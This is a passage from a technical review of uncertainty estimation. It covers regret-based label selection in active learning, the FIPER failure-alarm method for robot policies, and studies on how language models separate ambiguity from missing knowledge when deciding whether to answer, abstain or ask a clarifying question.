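The clerk's answer for a rejected input can also become a training label. Many researchers assume that new labels help most where epistemic uncertainty is highest, because that is the part of the uncertainty that more data can reduce. Paplhám and colleagues tested this assumption using the true regret, again calculated from several people's labels for each image.

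The experiments used seven small image collections from a suite called DCIC. In most of them, a network started with 500 labelled images and gained another 500 in each of eight rounds. The new images were either random or those with the highest regret under the current network. When each new image came with the full distribution of votes, choosing by regret kept average accuracy over the rounds within 3% of random choice on every collection. When each came with a single label, choosing by regret did worse than random choice on six of the seven, by up to 7.4%. Standard scores from the same network, such as entropy, beat the true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

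The average hides a change over time, as these results with single labels show:

| Collection | Average accuracy, random | Average accuracy, regret | Final accuracy, random | Final accuracy, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.510 | 0.477 | 0.519 | 0.523 |
| Plankton | 0.872 | 0.856 | 0.875 | 0.899 |
| Turkeys | 0.817 | 0.809 | 0.829 | 0.855 |
| Trees | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.789 | 0.785 |

After the last round, choosing by regret was ahead of random choice on five of the seven collections. It therefore hurt performance mostly while labels were scarce, which is when a good choice matters most.

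The main reason for the poor results is that regret describes the current model's error at one input, whereas a new label changes the model everywhere. The ideal score for choosing a single label is the *expected error reduction*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[E(x') - E_{\text{new}}(x')\big],$$

where $y$ is the unknown label of the candidate, $x'$ is a random input from the distribution on which the model will work, and $E_{\text{new}}$ is the regret after retraining with the new label. The Bayes risk cancels because retraining doesn't affect it.

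Suppose a rare species makes up 1% of the images and has a regret of 0.8, and one more label would halve that regret. The overall gain is $0.01 \times 0.4 = 0.004$. A common species makes up 30% of the images and has a regret of 0.2, and one more label would reduce it by a tenth. The overall gain is $0.3 \times 0.02 = 0.006$, so the label for the common species is worth more, even though its regret is a quarter as large.

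Choosing hundreds of images at once is another problem, because the images with the highest regret may resemble one another, and the network learns little from the second of two near-copies. Ambiguity may also contribute, since a single label doesn't show how divided the annotators were. On every collection, regret and ambiguity were more closely related with single labels than with full distributions. But on the pig photographs their correlation was only 0.12, and choosing by regret still did 6.4% worse than random choice, so ambiguity can't fully explain the poor results.

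The results were better for estimating people's ages from photographs. Paplhám and colleagues started with 100 labelled faces and added 100 in each of ten rounds. With full vote distributions, choosing by true regret gave a lower average error than random choice for all 14 methods, typically by 2.8%. For an ensemble, the error was 6.32 years with random choice, 6.12 with the true regret and 6.09 with the ensemble's own epistemic estimate. With single labels, the typical improvement was 7.5%, although the Laplace approximation reached an error of 26.9 years.

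Several differences could explain why regret worked better here. The batches were smaller, and training changed only a small network on top of fixed features. Ages also have an order, so a label for one face gives information about faces of similar age. The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered.

Splitting the uncertainty did not help much with choosing labels either. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy was 0.776 with random choice. With Monte Carlo dropout on the same network, it was 0.786 when choosing by the epistemic part, 0.788 by the aleatoric part and 0.787 by the total. Regret is still the right score for deciding whether an expert should take over an input, as in the epistemic reject option of Franc and Paplham, but deciding which answers to train on is a separate problem.

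### Stopping a robot

A robot can't simply withhold a prediction, because it is already moving. It has to stop, switch to a safe routine or call a person, preferably before it drops something. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, combined a novelty score with a measure of uncertainty about the robot's next movements. They studied *policies*, networks that learn from human demonstrations to turn camera images into short sequences of movements. Their method, FIPER, works as follows:

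1. One small network learns to reproduce the outputs of another network with fixed random weights, using only observations from successful runs. A large gap between the two outputs indicates a novel observation.
2. The policy proposes a batch of possible movement sequences, and FIPER estimates their entropy.
3. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps.
4. It raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds, which come from successful runs.

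Entropy suits this task better than variance. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may propose widely different movements, which have high variance. But if the movements form two tight clusters, their entropy can still be low, and the ambiguity is harmless because either path will work.

FIPER also differs from the usual two-threshold rule, which rejects an input if either score is high. Römer and colleagues require both scores to be high because a policy can handle some novel situations and its movements are sometimes uncertain even in successful runs.

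They tested FIPER on sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object in simulation, and on folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair with real robots. To provoke failures, they changed things like the blocks' size or the rope's starting position. The table gives averages over the five tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that did not.

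| Method | Balanced accuracy | Time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty score alone | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Movement entropy alone | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| Both scores high (FIPER) | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Most accurate earlier method | 0.69 | 0.35 |

Most of FIPER's advantage over movement entropy comes from the chair task, where its accuracy was 0.96 and each score alone reached 0.80. On the other four tasks, FIPER averaged about 0.74 and movement entropy 0.73. Römer and colleagues chose each method's window and threshold type using its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

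The comparison with an either-score alarm is more convincing. At its most accurate setting, that alarm caught 93% of failures but also interrupted 57% of successful runs. FIPER caught 91% and interrupted 35%. Requiring both scores thus avoided many false alarms while missing few additional failures, though the alarm came later, after 30% of the maximum run length instead of 20%. Where a failure could injure someone, the earlier alarm may be worth the extra interruptions. (Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms, but it doesn't cover the type of threshold behind FIPER's best results.)

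This rule is unsuitable for a digit classifier. It would accept the smudged digit, because that input is not novel, and it would also accept a shoe that the classifier confidently labels as a 7. Requiring both signals makes sense only if ambiguity among familiar inputs is mostly harmless and the model shows clear uncertainty on novel inputs it cannot classify correctly.

### Asking, abstaining or answering

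Language models can respond in more ways than a digit classifier, and their uncertainty has more causes. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. A model that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask what the user means. If a clear question has several correct answers, such as a request to name a desert animal, the model can give one of them.

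They prepared 539 questions in three versions, one for each cause, and tested 16 uncertainty scores on five language models. For the ambiguous version, only a request for clarification counted as correct. Their measure is 0 if answers are rejected in random order and 1 if they are rejected in a perfect order.

| Questions in the test | Worst score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, with one correct answer | 0.448 | 0.644 |
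| Clear, with several correct answers | 0.262 | 0.429 |
| Clear with one correct answer, mixed with ambiguous | 0.336 | 0.453 |
| All three versions | 0.308 | 0.426 |

All 16 methods did worse when uncertainty had a cause other than missing knowledge. Many of them measure how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly, so a model that names a camel and then a lizard looks uncertain even though both answers are right. These results show that a single score handles mixed causes poorly, but they can't show that a two-part method would do better, because every method tested produces a single score.

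*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) provides some evidence that information about ambiguity helps predict errors. Adding it to existing uncertainty scores improved error prediction for every model, score and dataset in the study, with an AUROC of up to 0.904 on the quiz questions of TriviaQA. But the method is trained on questions with ambiguity labels, which a builder may not have.

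Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why a model's answer probabilities are not enough to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model assigns probabilities to the $K$ possible answers to a question. If these match the true probabilities, the model's regret under log loss is zero. If the only correct answer is the one with the lowest predicted probability, which is at most $1/K$, the regret is at least $\log K$. The predicted probabilities can be the same in both cases, so no score that uses only them can distinguish the two.

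An ensemble does not remove the problem entirely. If each member is certain of a different answer and all the answers are equally likely to be correct, the averaged prediction is perfect even though the mutual information is at its maximum. Mutual information is therefore not guaranteed to match the regret on an individual question. It can still be the *expected* regret, which averages over everything the ensemble considers plausible.

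Tomov and colleagues tested existing scores on questions with several correct answers and found that they performed close to randomly. They estimated the true answer probabilities by counting how often each answer appears with the question's subject in a body of text. For a component of the "fire triangle", the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. A model that gives "heat" a probability of 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each has a regret of about 1.9 nats relative to these estimates, even though its answer is always right. Near-random performance at estimating this regret therefore matters less if the user needs only one correct answer.

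Ambiguity can also come from an incomplete question, which the user can clarify. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes generating several clarified versions of a question and having the model answer each. Disagreement between the answers to different versions measures ambiguity, and the uncertainty that remains within each version measures missing knowledge. Suppose someone asks when the war ended, and the clarified versions specify the First and the Second World War. If the model confidently answers 1918 for the first and 1945 for the second, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all from ambiguity, and the model should ask which war the user means. If it is evenly split between the two years for both versions, the total is still 1 bit, but all of it comes from missing knowledge, so asking would not help.

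The calculation resembles the one for disagreement between networks in an ordinary ensemble, except that disagreement between answers to the clarified questions counts as aleatoric uncertainty rather than epistemic. *Position* argues that the two terms fit conversations with a chatbot poorly, because the chatbot can reduce the uncertainty by asking a follow-up question. It proposes treating missing details in the user's request as a separate category, *underspecification*.

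*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) puts this into practice with a prompt. At every step, a language model rates how incomplete the request seems, from 0 to 1, and separately rates its confidence in its next action. An incompleteness rating of at least 0.5 triggers a question to the user. Matsnev tested five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing details such as a product's colour from half of the requests.

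The separate report improved the F1 score for asking on the household tasks by 73% over a single confidence number, and by 36% over a version that also remembered its earlier confidence. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests that prompted a question. The average F1 was 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 in the shop. Both averages are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks, which would score about 0.67 because half of its questions would be necessary and it would miss no incomplete request.

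Accuracy is a clearer measure because it also credits the agent for not asking when the request is complete. The models made the right choice about 68% of the time on the household tasks and 49% of the time in the shop, compared with about 50% for always asking. If an unnecessary question is as bad as a missed one, the separate report would be better than always asking in the household but not in the shop. Newer models may judge requests better than these five, which included GPT-5.1.

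The extra report may also have slightly reduced how many tasks the models completed. Across all of Matsnev's tests, including some without incomplete requests, the models completed 28.6% of tasks with the single confidence number and 27.0% with two separate reports. In runs that failed only with the separate reports, the models often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete.

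The best threshold varied widely between models. On the household tasks, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 increased DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 score from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A builder who changes the model therefore has to set the threshold again, using both complete and incomplete requests.
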